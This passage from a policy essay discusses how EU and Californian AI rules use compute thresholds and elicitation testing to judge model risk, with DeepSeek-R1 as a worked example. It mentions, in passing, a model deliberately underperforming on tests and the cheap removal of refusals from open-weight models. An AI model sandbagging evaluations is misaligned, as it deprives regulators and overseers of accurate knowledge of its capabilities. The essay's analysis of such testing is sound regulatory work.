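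The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, has the most detailed elicitation requirements of these rules. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model and to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The methods it lists include fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolding, tools and more computing power when the model runs. Testers must at least match what relevant malicious actors could do, and must reproduce the conditions in which people are expected to use the model.

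The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for abilities that the tests failed to bring out. If further post-training, new tools or more computing power during use materially changes a model's capabilities, the signatory may have to update its report to the regulator. Like the company policies, the Code sets no number for the margin. Gains vary so widely between tasks that a single number would probably be wrong for most of them, but without one a regulator will find it hard to say that a margin is too small.

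Under a different rule in the Commission's guidelines, an outsider who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 1 × 10^25, so a company that trains it further with 1.2 × 10^25 becomes a provider, while one that uses 0.1 × 10^25 does not. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

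Very few modifications come near the one-third threshold. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would fall far below it, and so would the post-training of the larger Olmo 3 Think model, which used 8.6% as much compute as training its base model. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes much less. The threshold spares the many small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, which is a good reason to have it. But people who make a model more dangerous will almost never reach it either, so most of the burden of anticipating such changes stays with the original developer.

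### The dispute over compute thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model exists. A developer has to reserve chips and plan a training run in advance, so it can estimate the number of operations early, whereas dangerous abilities can only be tested once there is a model. A threshold also covers few companies, because few can afford training on that scale. And a count of operations doesn't depend on a tester's skill or on whether the model made a proper attempt.

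Newsom argued the opposite in his veto message. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The evidence on post-training has since strengthened that objection. GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, probably with less training compute. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations receives an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 10, it may perform some tasks as well as a model trained with 2 × 10^26, but it stays far below SB 53's threshold.

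DeepSeek-R1, one of the leading reasoning models of early 2025, would have fallen below both thresholds. Its base model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Even with the reinforcement learning added, the total is well under the European threshold and roughly a thirtieth of the Californian one.

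Defenders of thresholds reply that compute should only decide which developers have to examine their models more closely, and that tests should settle how dangerous a model is. They can add that training that uses little compute needs a strong base model, and that the strongest bases usually come from developers already over the threshold. This is true at the frontier, but R1 shows that a base well below the threshold can be strong enough for impressive results. Regulators can also adjust their rules. The Commission can change its threshold or designate a model below it, and a California agency has to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year.

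Lowering the compute threshold would catch more models like R1, but also many harmless ones, and better methods would soon make the new threshold out of date. Compute therefore seems reasonable for choosing which companies must test their models, but not for deciding that a model doesn't need testing.

Both leading American developers have proposed going further. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block either step. Such a rule would cover dangerous post-training only if it treated a major reinforcement learning run as training in its own right.

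Hours later, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Lower perplexity is better, and a model has a perplexity of 8 if the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct next tokens is one in eight. Because perplexity measures how well a model performs rather than the compute used to train it, it would reflect gains from more efficient pre-training that a compute count misses.

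Measuring perplexity would do little to track gains from post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques like step-by-step reasoning, and that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers rather than better prediction of ordinary text, so its 62-point gain on AIME might barely have changed its perplexity. The other evaluations would have to detect such gains, and they would face the same elicitation problems as any other test.
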